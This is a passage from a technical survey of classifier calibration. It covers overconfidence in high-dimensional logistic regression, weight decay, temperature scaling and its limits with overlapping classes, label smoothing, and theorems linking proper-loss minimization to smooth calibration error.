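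Inflation and random error both lengthen the fitted weights. In the scaling used by Bai and colleagues,

$$\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 = \alpha^2\lVert w_\star\rVert^2 + \frac{d}{n}s^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\alpha\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}$$

Only the random error changes the direction. Sur and Candès give values of $\alpha$ and $s$ for a signal strength of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Putting them into the formula for $\Delta_p$ gives the last column here:

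| Examples per feature | $\alpha$ | $s$ | Fitted length (true length 2.24) | Cosine | True probability when the classifier states 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 3.35 | 2.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 4.74 | 3.97 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The gap grows from 0.09 to 0.21 when the number of examples per feature halves, so it is large even at sample sizes that textbooks consider safe. With 100 examples per feature, the first-order formula of Bai and colleagues gives a gap of only about 0.008.

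The theory's predictions are accurate at realistic sizes. With 800 features and 8,000 examples, Sur and Candès measured an average inflation factor of 1.1681, compared with a predicted 1.1678. The theory applies only if the training data are not separable. The data become separable if there are too many features for the number of examples or if the signal is too strong. When the labels do not depend on the features, the data become separable once there are fewer than two examples per feature.

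### Output functions that produce underconfidence

Bai and colleagues also replace the logistic function with other increasing functions that are symmetric around zero, changing the training loss so that unlimited data would still recover the true weights. Whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident then depends on the function's curvature. Wherever the function is concave (bending downwards) at a logit above zero, the classifier is overconfident at the corresponding $p$ for small enough $d/n$. The logistic function is concave at every positive logit, so a classifier that uses it is overconfident at every $p$ above 0.5.

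To get underconfidence, they constructed a function that is convex (bending upwards) at small positive logits:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

The function is 0 below this range and 1 above it, though the proof uses a slightly smoothed version. Averaging over $Z$ can now raise the probability, and the inflation factor falls below 1. Together, these effects can outweigh the others and make the classifier underconfident. In the simulations, however, the classifier was underconfident only when it stated a probability between 0.5 and 0.51. No function can make the classifier underconfident everywhere, because an increasing function that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere.

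This example is therefore mainly of theoretical interest. It shows that estimating many weights from limited data does not always lead to overconfidence, but it does not involve cross-entropy, which is usually paired with the logistic function. It also cannot explain why some networks trained with cross-entropy are underconfident.

### Simulations and images

The theorem describes a limit in which $n$ and $d$ are infinite, so Bai and colleagues checked it with 100 features and between 4 and 100 examples per feature. Logistic regression was overconfident at every ratio, and the gap was larger with fewer examples per feature. The measured curves almost matched the predicted ones. Because the closed form gives the exact error for any fitted weights, they needed no test set and avoided the binning problems that affect ECE.

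They also trained a logistic classifier directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images from five of the ten classes. There were 25,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, and the classifier had 15,360 weights. It was overconfident, particularly at high confidence. But a linear function of the pixels is a poor model of what a photograph shows, so the overconfidence could also come from using the wrong model class.

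To rule that out, the researchers drew new labels at random from the fitted classifier's probabilities and trained a second classifier on them. The second classifier could represent the true probabilities exactly, yet it was even more overconfident than the first. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on Gaussian inputs or on having only two classes. The sample was still fairly small relative to the number of features, with about eight images per pixel value.

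### What an L2 penalty changes

Weight decay (an L2 penalty) shortens the fitted weights, but it can shorten them too much. In the example with a cosine of 0.95, weights of length 1.5 in the same direction would make the classifier underconfident, since the true probability would be 0.93 when it predicts a probability of 0.9.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, derive the exact effect of the penalty, which also changes the direction. Their labels follow a probit model: the label is the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$. They scale the problem so that $w_\star\cdot x$ has variance 1. With $R$ for the length of the fitted weights on this scale and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, their formula becomes

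$$\Delta_p = p - \Phi\left(\frac{\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p)}{R\,\sqrt{\sin^2\theta + \tau^2}}\right)$$

As the penalty grows from zero, the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident.

The formula also helps explain why one penalty may not be best for both accuracy and calibration. In this model, the share of wrong predictions on new data is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

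which does not depend on $R$. The penalty strength that gives the best direction, and so the best accuracy, need not give the right length for calibration. Bai and colleagues make the same point in a remark, and the Gaussian model of Berta and colleagues has the same split between direction and length.

A classifier can be overconfident even when its weight vector points in an almost ideal direction. With ten examples per feature and a $\tau$ of 0.5, logistic regression without a penalty misclassified 17.4% of new examples, compared with 17.3% for the best possible method, which averages over all plausible weights. A penalty could therefore hardly improve accuracy, but the unpenalized classifier was clearly overconfident, and a well-chosen penalty improved its calibration.

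In practice, developers choose the penalty using validation data. Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty that minimizes classification errors with the one that minimizes cross-entropy. The two gave very similar accuracy and loss on new data. At a stated probability of 0.75, the penalty chosen by cross-entropy usually left much less overconfidence, and with few examples per feature it led to mild underconfidence. Cross-entropy is therefore a sensible default for choosing the penalty, although choosing by classification errors gave better calibration when there were many examples and noisy labels.

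The penalty chosen using cross-entropy improved calibration but made the stated probabilities less informative about individual inputs. Among inputs with a stated probability of 0.75, the stated value was closer to the truth on average under this penalty, but the probabilities given by the best possible method varied more.

A simpler remedy is to choose the penalty that gives the weights a good direction and correct their length afterwards. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) shows that, for Gaussian inputs and a fixed scale of the true logit, the angle $\theta$ is the only unknown needed to calibrate a linear classifier. Li and Sur estimate $\theta$ from data and replace each predicted probability with the average over $Z$ in the formula of Bai and colleagues. If the labels follow a probit model, Platt scaling, which fits a slope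 and an intercept to the logits, converges to the same predictions with enough held-out data. The logistic function is close enough to a probit that dividing the logits by a single number nearly suffices for a logistic model too. In the earlier example with fitted weights of length 2.2, dividing every logit by 1.24 gives the true probability to within about 0.002 at predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99.

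### More parameters for the same data

In the model of Bai and colleagues, every additional weight comes with an additional input feature that may affect the label, so a larger $d$ means both a larger model and a harder problem. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a random-features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the second. Widening the first layer enlarges the model without changing the inputs or the labels.

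The experiment used two examples per input dimension and varied the number of random features. With almost no penalty, the test error showed double descent. As the network grew, the error rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the network can just fit every training label, and then fell again. The calibration error followed a similar curve. At the threshold, when the classifier stated a probability of 0.75, the true probability averaged only 0.5, so the classifier's confidence carried no information.

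The decline after this peak requires some penalty, however small. With no penalty, the weights would grow without bound at every size beyond the threshold. The classifier would then output 0.75 only for inputs almost exactly on its decision boundary, and the calibration error at this level would remain at 0.25.

Results with a tuned penalty are therefore better evidence about the effect of size. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that minimized classification errors, the peak in test error disappeared, but the peak in calibration error remained. The classifier was overconfident at every size, most of all near the threshold. When they chose the penalty that minimized cross-entropy, the classifier was better calibrated and went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of features grew. Adding parameters to a network well past the threshold can therefore improve calibration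 if the amount of data stays the same.

This may be relevant to the experiments by Tao and colleagues, in which calibration on CIFAR-10 first worsened and then improved as networks became wider. The match is only suggestive, because the worst-calibrated networks may not have been near their interpolation threshold. The random-features model also had very noisy labels, so even a classifier that used the true probabilities would have been wrong on 33% of examples, whereas most CIFAR-10 photographs have one clear label.

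### From linear models to deep networks

The assumption that inputs are Gaussian is probably the least restrictive one in this theory. Sur and Candès repeated one of their experiments with features that took only three values, like the genetic variants in medical studies, and found the same inflation factor of about 1.5. Li and Sur cite a range of results suggesting that such formulas hold for any features without heavy tails.

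The assumption of fixed features is a more serious limitation. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier, so its weights also have a length and a direction. But the earlier layers learned their features from the same labels that the last layer fits. The features may therefore separate the classes better on training images than on new ones, whereas the theory assumes that both sets of features follow the same distribution. Clarté and colleagues list the lack of feature learning as a limitation of their model.

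The rate of $d/n$ does not carry over to deep networks either. The theorem of Bai and colleagues requires $d/n$ to be small, and many deep networks have more parameters than training examples. Parameter count would not be a useful substitute, because more parameters sometimes improved calibration in the random-features model. The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training before that point.

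The distinction between length and direction is the part of the theory most likely to apply to deep networks. Logits should be smaller when the direction is imperfect than when it is perfect, but fitting the training labels does not make this correction. The theory also gives a reason to expect little overconfidence when data are very plentiful. This is consistent with the low test ECE that Carrell and colleagues found when they trained a vision transformer on a million different images.

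## What a single temperature repairs and what it leaves

In the linear model of Bai and colleagues, dividing every logit by one number removes nearly all the overconfidence, whether it comes from the length of the fitted weights or from their direction. No theorem extends this result to deep networks, so temperature scaling is useful there as a diagnostic. The calibration error it removes came from logits that were uniformly too large or too small, and the rest has another source.

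### How one fits the temperature

Write $s$ for $1/T$, so that the scaled logits are $s z_k$. On $n$ held-out examples, the derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_k p_{ik}(s)\,z_{ik} \;-\; z_{i,y_i}\Big)$$

where $p_{ik}(s)$ is the scaled probability of class $k$ for example $i$. At the best temperature this is zero, so the average logit of the observed class equals the average logit that the probabilities predict. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under those probabilities. It is never negative, so the loss has a single valley and any simple search will find the bottom. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

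Suppose that many held-out inputs have the logits (4, 1, 0) from the earlier example, and that their labels are class 1 in 80% of cases, class 2 in 15% and class 3 in 5%. The average logit of the observed class is then 3.35. The average under the unscaled probabilities is 3.79, and a temperature of 1.62 lowers it to 3.35. The probabilities become 0.806, 0.126 and 0.068, which are much closer to the true frequencies than the original 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. They still don't match exactly, because one temperature cannot generally match the frequency of every class.

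Scaling keeps the logits in the same order, so every predicted class stays the same. The examples used to fit $T$ must be held out from training. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its training loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, so fitting $T$ on those examples would make the overconfidence worse.

### One parameter against ten thousand

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible methods. Vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own number and adds an offset. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. The comparison also included histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images and 10,000 test images, the results were:

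| Method | Fitted parameters | ECE | Test error | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |
| Histogram binning | varies | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | varies | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |

Dividing the logits by a single temperature removed more than 90% of the ECE and 30% of the test NLL. Guo and colleagues infer that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that a network's logits are wrong mostly because they are all too large by the same factor.

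Matrix scaling is weak evidence for this. It has twice as many parameters as there were held-out images, so it would overfit regardless of the form the miscalibration took, and its increased test error shows that it did. Vector scaling is a fairer test. It could have given each class its own scale, but the fitted scales were nearly equal.

CIFAR-10 allows another check, because matrix scaling needs only 110 parameters there. For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling lowered the test NLL from 0.329 to 0.210, and matrix scaling lowered it to 0.205. The further reduction from the extra 109 parameters was less than a twentieth of the reduction from temperature scaling.

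The claim holds less well on other data. A perfectly calibrated network could have an expected ECE of up to about 1.5% on 10,000 images with 15 bins, so the 1.26% on CIFAR-100 may be entirely noise. On ImageNet, with 25,000 test images, this ceiling is about 1%, and the two networks still had ECEs of 1.86% and 1.99% after scaling. For the network that classified news articles into 20 categories, scaling reduced the ECE from 8.02% to 4.11%, and the ceiling is about 1.8%. Temperature scaling removed about two thirds of the measured error on ImageNet and half of it on the news articles, and some of the remaining error is miscalibration rather than noise.

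The comparison also misses some kinds of error. Every method in the table uses only the logits, so none can correct an error that depends on some other feature of the input. ECE covers only the predicted class, and temperature scaling ranked lower when Nixon and colleagues measured calibration for each class separately. The evidence supports only the claim that, on ordinary test images, most of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from logits that are too large by a common factor.

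This is consistent with overfitting in the log-likelihood, where training keeps enlarging the logits after the network has fit its labels. As that explanation predicts, Guo and colleagues found that the best temperature for a network on CIFAR-100 rose throughout training.

### Classes that overlap

A single temperature works only if the network's logits are smaller on harder inputs. Suppose that in a problem with $K$ classes, half of the inputs each have one certain label and the other half are ambiguous between two equally likely classes. The network has memorized its training labels and is equally confident everywhere, so on an ambiguous input it picks one of the two classes and is right half the time. It gives all the remaining classes equal probability.

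The network's accuracy is 75%, and the best temperature gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75, so the ECE is now zero. But the network spreads the remaining 0.25 evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, although all of it belongs on one of them. Its NLL is $0.56 + 0.25\ln(K-1)$, which is 1.11 with 10 classes and 2.29 with 1,000. The true probabilities would give 0.35 in both cases.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the network interpolates, with a margin above $\log K$ on every training example, and that its logits barely change in a small neighbourhood around many of these examples. A new input in a region where classes overlap then often lies close to a training example, and the network is nearly certain of that example's label. In their simplest case, each class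 overlaps with one other on a share $1-\alpha$ of its range. Even if one chooses the temperature using the true probabilities, the expected KL divergence from the truth to the forecast is at least of order

$$\Big(1-\alpha-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\log K$$

A forecast that gives every class $1/K$ also has a divergence of order $\log K$, so Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled network as asymptotically no better than random. This comparison ignores constant factors. In the example with 1,000 classes, the uniform forecast has an NLL of 6.91, three times that of the scaled network.

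The theorem uses KL divergence to the true probabilities, a stricter standard than calibration because it also counts the failure to tell clear inputs from ambiguous ones, which is a failure of refinement. In the example, ECE can be zero while the divergence is large. The theorem also assumes that the wrong classes' logits stay within a constant of each other, so the bound would not apply to a network that gave the second plausible class a clearly higher logit than the implausible ones. To support this assumption, Chidambaram and Ge report the average largest and second-largest logits on three image datasets (14.6 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, for instance). These averages show large margins, but not that the wrong classes' logits are close together.

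They also prove that changing how the network is trained can avoid the problem. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of inputs, with their labels averaged in the same way. Where two classes overlap, many of these averages combine both, so the network learns intermediate probabilities. For a version of Mixup that combines more than two inputs, and under further conditions on the data, the divergence stays below a constant however many classes there are.

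Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem because they don't show how much error the best temperature would have left. They trained a ResNeXt-50 without weight decay or data augmentation and reported an NLL of 5.50 on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would make the forecast uniform and give an NLL of 4.61, so the fitted temperature cannot have been close to the best one. On an artificial problem with two classes, the scaled NLL reached 4.30, compared with 0.69 for a uniform forecast. Scaling lowered the NLL by about 9% in each of the nine image experiments, which is roughly what a temperature of 1.1 would do to a very overconfident network.

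### Labels on which people disagree

Ambiguous inputs are easiest to study where many people have labelled the same item. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) uses two such datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI takes sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and has 100 judgments for each pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

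Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary data with a single label per item, and an "oracle" temperature on half of the items with human label distributions. He then compared the two on the other half, using the Brier score between the predicted probabilities and the distribution of human answers:

| Data | Increase in Brier score from using single labels | Oracle temperature ÷ ordinary temperature |
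|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, three ResNets | 0.002 to 0.003 | 1.26 to 1.32 |
| ChaosNLI from SNLI, three language models | 0.045 to 0.053 | about 2.2 to 3.5 (both ChaosNLI parts) |
| ChaosNLI from MNLI, three language models | 0.074 to 0.134 | as above |

The disagreement hardly matters for photographs, but for sentence pairs the ordinary temperature is much too low. The title claims more than the experiment shows, because the oracle is also a single temperature. The gap therefore measures the error added by fitting that temperature to the wrong labels, but not the error left by the best one.

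The reason is that the two targets require different confidences. If 60 of 100 people choose A on an item, the majority-vote label is always A and the ideal confidence in A is 1, whereas the ideal confidence is 0.6 when the target is the distribution of answers. No recalibration method can meet both targets, and Dogah found similar gaps with isotonic regression. But if each held-out label were the answer of one randomly chosen person, the expected cross-entropy would be the same as with the full distribution, and so would the best temperature. With enough items, collecting one random answer per item could therefore suffice.

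Other differences between the two fits probably enlarge the gap. The ordinary temperature minimizes cross-entropy, while the oracle minimizes the Brier score used in the comparison. The oracle is also fitted to items from the same collection as the test items, and ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous pairs. Dogah reports that the gap grows with model size on CIFAR-10H and the SNLI pairs, but the order reverses on the MNLI pairs. Size may not be the cause on the SNLI pairs, because accuracy there fell from 75% for the smallest model to 53% for the largest.

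### Networks that are harder to recalibrate

If training can keep a network's confidence down, it might seem that the network would need less repair and end up better calibrated. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with three changes to the training loss. Label smoothing moves a small part of each label from the observed class to all the classes equally. An L1 penalty discourages large logits. Focal loss, $-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$, gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well. For a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

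| Training loss | ECE before scaling | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.43% | 2.51 | 0.95% |
| Label smoothing | 2.72% | 0.96 | 2.54% |
| L1 penalty | 2.93% | 0.95 | 2.71% |
| Focal loss | 3.00% | 0.76 | 1.39% |

Plain cross-entropy has the worst calibration before temperature scaling and the best after it. The fitted temperatures help explain the reversal. The cross-entropy network's logits were about 2.5 times too large, which a single temperature can correct. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty had already brought the overall scale of the logits close to its best value, so a single temperature could do little to reduce their remaining error.

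A simple two-class case shows how this can happen. Half of the inputs are easy, and a network is right on 99% of them. The other half are hard, and it is right on 70%. One version of the network has margins exactly twice as large as they should be, and another has had its margins squeezed together:

| Network | Confidence on easy inputs | Confidence on hard inputs | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
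|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins doubled | 0.9999 | 0.845 | 7.7% | 2 | 0% |
| Margins squeezed | 0.95 | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.90 | 4.9% |

The second network is underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones, so any temperature that helps one group hurts the other. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' reliability diagrams, the regularized networks remained overconfident on uncertain examples even after scaling. They also recorded when the network learned each training example for good, as a sign of how hard the example was. With cross-entropy, the largest logits varied widely and differed between examples learned early and late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty compressed these logits into a narrow range, with little difference between early and late examples.

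Wang and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, but ECE can't show whether information was lost. In the squeezed example, the two groups still have different confidences, so a more flexible method could calibrate them perfectly. Histogram binning reduced the label-smoothed network's ECE to 0.94% on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.74% for cross-entropy. This doesn't prove the information survived, because even a network that barely separates easy inputs from hard ones can have a low ECE after binning.

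*Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) provides better evidence because it also reports the NLL after temperature scaling, which is the sum of the refinement term and any remaining calibration error. In two sets of experiments, each on four image datasets, label smoothing gave higher accuracy but a worse rescaled NLL than standard training in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.2%, while the rescaled NLL rose from 0.99 to 1.05. Label smoothing therefore leaves probabilities that a single temperature cannot fully repair.

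The pattern has exceptions. In the 2021 experiments, label smoothing and cross-entropy were nearly equal on CIFAR-100 after scaling (1.37% and 1.35%), and the L1 penalty did better than cross-entropy on news articles. In the 2024 experiments, focal loss more than halved the rescaled ECE on CIFAR-100.

Guo and colleagues had found that more weight decay lowers ECE. Wang and Zhang confirm this up to a point for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but the ECE after temperature scaling kept rising as weight decay increased. In their main comparison on this dataset, weight decay raised the rescaled ECE from 2.61% to 4.60%, but it also raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.3% and lowered the rescaled NLL from 0.99 to 0.92. Rescaled ECE alone would therefore favor the network without weight decay, but the network with it gave better probabilities as measured by NLL, a proper loss, because its gain in refinement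 outweighed the extra calibration error.

Training a network to be more overconfident can improve its calibration after temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues designed an "inverse focal loss", $-(1+p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$, which gives extra weight to examples that the network already fits well. Compared with cross-entropy, it generally raised the ECE before scaling but lowered the ECE after scaling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not on SVHN or the news articles. They argue that developers should design training and recalibration as one process instead of penalizing confidence during training.

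Wang and Zhang looked inside the network for the source of the remaining calibration error. They froze a trained network, fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output, and measured each classifier's ECE after temperature scaling. This ECE fell through the lower layers and then rose sharply in the last few. Between the 15th and 17th layers of a ResNet-18, it rose considerably while accuracy improved by only 0.14 points, and the input image became much harder to reconstruct from the features. Wang and Zhang suggest that the top layers discard too much information about the input, which makes the network harder to recalibrate.

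That evidence is a correlation, so they also changed the training, freezing the layers one group at a time from the top down so that the last layers train for the fewest epochs. On CIFAR-100, the rescaled ECE fell from 2.61% to 0.93% in one set of experiments, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.5%. In the other set, the rescaled ECE fell from 2.73% to 1.09%, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.2%. Long training of the top layers seems to cause some of the error that a temperature cannot remove. It is less certain that it does so by discarding information, because freezing those layers also limits how closely they can fit the training labels.

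## When minimizing a proper loss does produce calibration

Temperature scaling corrects a network's probabilities after training. Błasiok and colleagues ask when training alone produces calibrated probabilities. They study binary classification, where a model outputs $f(x)$, the predicted probability of class 1.

Many people assume that minimizing a proper loss is enough. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, gave this as the reason why logistic regression is well calibrated by default. The counterexample is the problem introduced earlier, in which two classes overlap between −1 and 1. The best logistic curve for it is about $\sigma(1.45x)$. This curve is overconfident in the overlap, where the true probability is 0.5, and underconfident everywhere else:

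| Forecast | Expected cross-entropy | Average gap between forecast and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every input | 0.693 | 0 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.424 | 0.12 |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | 0 |

Temperature scaling cannot help here, because dividing the logit by a number gives another logistic curve, and training has already found the best one. But a different function of the output can recover the true probabilities. It replaces outputs below 0.19 with 0, outputs above 0.81 with 1, and everything in between with 0.5.

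### Calibration as a kind of local optimality

This suggests a general test. Let $\ell(y, v)$ be a strictly proper loss for a forecast $v$ and a label $y$. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$E[\ell(Y, f(X))] \le E[\ell(Y, \kappa(f(X)))]$$

for every function $\kappa$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$.

Suppose first that $f$ is calibrated. Among the inputs with output $v$, class 1 occurs with frequency $v$, so no forecast has a lower expected loss on them than $v$. Replacing $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ therefore cannot lower that loss, and averaging over all outputs gives the inequality.

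Now suppose that $f$ is not calibrated, and let $\kappa(v)$ be the actual frequency of class 1 among inputs with output $v$. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ lowers the expected loss on those inputs whenever the two values differ. They differ with positive probability, so the inequality fails.

The test compares $f$ only with functions of its own output, so a model can pass it with a loss far above the minimum, as the constant forecast of 0.5 does.

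Decision trees show how a model class can pass the test automatically. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf a probability. Applying $\kappa$ to the output changes only these probabilities, so the result is another tree of the same shape. If no change to the probabilities would lower the expected loss, the tree is calibrated.

### The post-processing gap

A neural network cannot represent every possible $\kappa$, because some of these functions jump. It also doesn't need to be perfectly calibrated, only close. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only corrections of the form $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ has a slope between −1 and 1. For squared loss, the post-processing gap is the largest reduction that these corrections can achieve:

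$$\mathrm{pGap}(f) = E[(Y - f(X))^2] - \inf_{\kappa} E[(Y - \kappa(f(X)))^2]$$

They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error introduced earlier, which for two classes is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} E[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))]$$

where $\eta$ and its slope both stay between −1 and 1. The main theorem is that each quantity limits the other:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

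Both sides follow from expanding a square:

$$E[(Y - f - \eta)^2] = E[(Y-f)^2] - 2E[(Y-f)\,\eta] + E[\eta^2]$$

The last term is never negative, so a correction can reduce the loss by at most $2E[(Y-f)\,\eta]$, which is at most $2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$. For the other side, write $\beta$ for the smooth calibration error, take the $\eta$ that attains it, and use $\beta\eta$ as the correction. The loss falls by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2E[\eta^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$. (If the corrected forecast leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only lowers the loss further.)

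Two examples show why the bounds are so far apart. If a model gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads, its smooth calibration error is 0.1 but its post-processing gap is only 0.01. Suppose instead that a model outputs 0.4 for inputs that always belong to class 0 and 0.6 for equally common inputs that always belong to class 1. Its smooth calibration error is only 0.04, because moving both outputs to 0.5 would calibrate it, but its gap is 0.07, because a correction can move the outputs apart to 0.3 and 0.7. A small gap guarantees a small calibration error, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.0001.

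### What changes for cross-entropy

The same definition does not work for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Suppose two equally common inputs belong to class 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and a model outputs $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for them. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the possible reduction in cross-entropy grows without limit. It is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and 2.4 when it is one in a trillion.

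Błasiok and colleagues solve this by correcting the logit $g(x)$ instead of the probability. The new logit is $g + \eta(g)$, where $\eta$ has a slope between −1 and 1 and changes the logit by at most 4. They also define a dual smooth calibration error, which uses functions of the logit with a slope of at most 1/4, the steepest slope of the logistic function. The inequality becomes

$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}}(g)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}_{\text{dual}}(g) \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}}(g)$$

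The smooth calibration error is never larger than the dual error, so it is at most 0.1 if no allowed correction lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.02.

Dividing the logit by a temperature of 0.5 or more is an allowed correction as long as it moves no logit by more than 4. The drop in test loss from temperature scaling is then a lower bound on the gap. The logistic curve in the counterexample has a gap even though no temperature improves it, because a correction that flattens the middle of the curve and steepens its ends lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.04.

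These theorems cover only two classes. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a version for more classes. In their theorem, confidence matches accuracy exactly when no correction to the predicted class's logit can lower the expected cross-entropy, where a correction is an amount between −1 and 1 that depends only on the confidence. Full calibration requires the same of a much larger family of corrections, which can depend on the whole vector of probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this family too large for a model to learn, so they expect training to produce calibration of the predicted class but not full calibration.

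### Why depth helps

A correction of the logit maps one number to another, so a few extra layers can approximate it. Inserting these layers just before the final logistic function produces a slightly deeper network. Logistic regression cannot include such layers, because its logit must be a linear function of the features and a nonlinear correction would make it nonlinear.

Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for structural risk minimization, which minimizes the loss plus a penalty for complexity:

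$$E[(Y - f(X))^2] + \lambda\,\mu(f)$$

Here $\mu(f)$ measures the complexity of $f$, for example by its depth, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result assumes that applying an allowed correction to any function in the model class gives another function in the class and raises $\mu$ by at most 1. The minimizer then has a post-processing gap of at most $\lambda$, and so a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

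A correction adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it can't lower the minimizer's loss by more than $\lambda$. Otherwise, the corrected function would have a lower total of loss and penalty than the minimizer. With a $\lambda$ of 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1, however far the model is from the true probabilities.

In a related procedure, which resembles what developers do by hand, one finds the model with the lowest loss at a given size, then at a size larger by one correction, and repeats this until the larger model lowers the loss by no more than $\alpha$. With squared loss, this takes at most $1/\alpha$ steps, and the final model has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

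Both guarantees assume that training finds the exact minimum over a whole class of models and that the loss being minimized is the expected loss on the population. Neither assumption holds for a deep network.

### Guarantees from finite data

Later work removes the second assumption for simpler models. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training with an L2 penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the fitted function. They assume two classes, a norm of at most 1, and a model class that contains every corrected version of its own functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

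$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda + e} + 6R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $e$ is how far training stopped above the minimum of the penalized loss, and $R_n$ measures how well the model class can fit random labels. The first term limits the calibration error on the training data, and the others limit how much worse it can be on new data.

They apply this to kernel ridge regression, which uses squared loss, and kernel logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy. Kernel methods make predictions from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The condition on the model class is strict. It holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, when each input is a single number, but fails in higher dimensions. It also fails for the Gaussian kernel in any dimension. The one-dimensional case is still useful because a method that recalibrates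 another model takes that model's logit as its only input. For the other cases, they prove a weaker bound that does not need the condition.

The guarantees require very large samples. For one-dimensional ridge regression with the Laplace kernel, the bound on calibration error is roughly $\sqrt{\lambda} + 30/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. Even with the best $\lambda$, the bound is 0.35 for a million examples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 140 million. In the experiments, the actual calibration error also fell as the sample grew. With ridge regression on artificial data, it was lowest at a moderate $\lambda$, which fits the bound, since one term grows with $\lambda$ and the other shrinks.

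A companion paper, *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025), proves bounds for small (two-layer) neural networks, kernel boosting and gradient-boosted trees, again with two classes. The bounds for networks and kernel boosting assume that some function separates the training classes by a fixed margin. Under this assumption, the model becomes both correct and confident on almost all of its training data, which makes its calibration error small. This does not explain how a network can give an accurate probability of 0.7 when the outcome is uncertain. The result for trees needs no margin, but the trees must be at least as deep as the number of features. With 20 features, a tree can have about a million leaves, and the bound is useful only with many more examples than that.

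None of these results covers the deep networks that people actually train.

### The explanation from data scale

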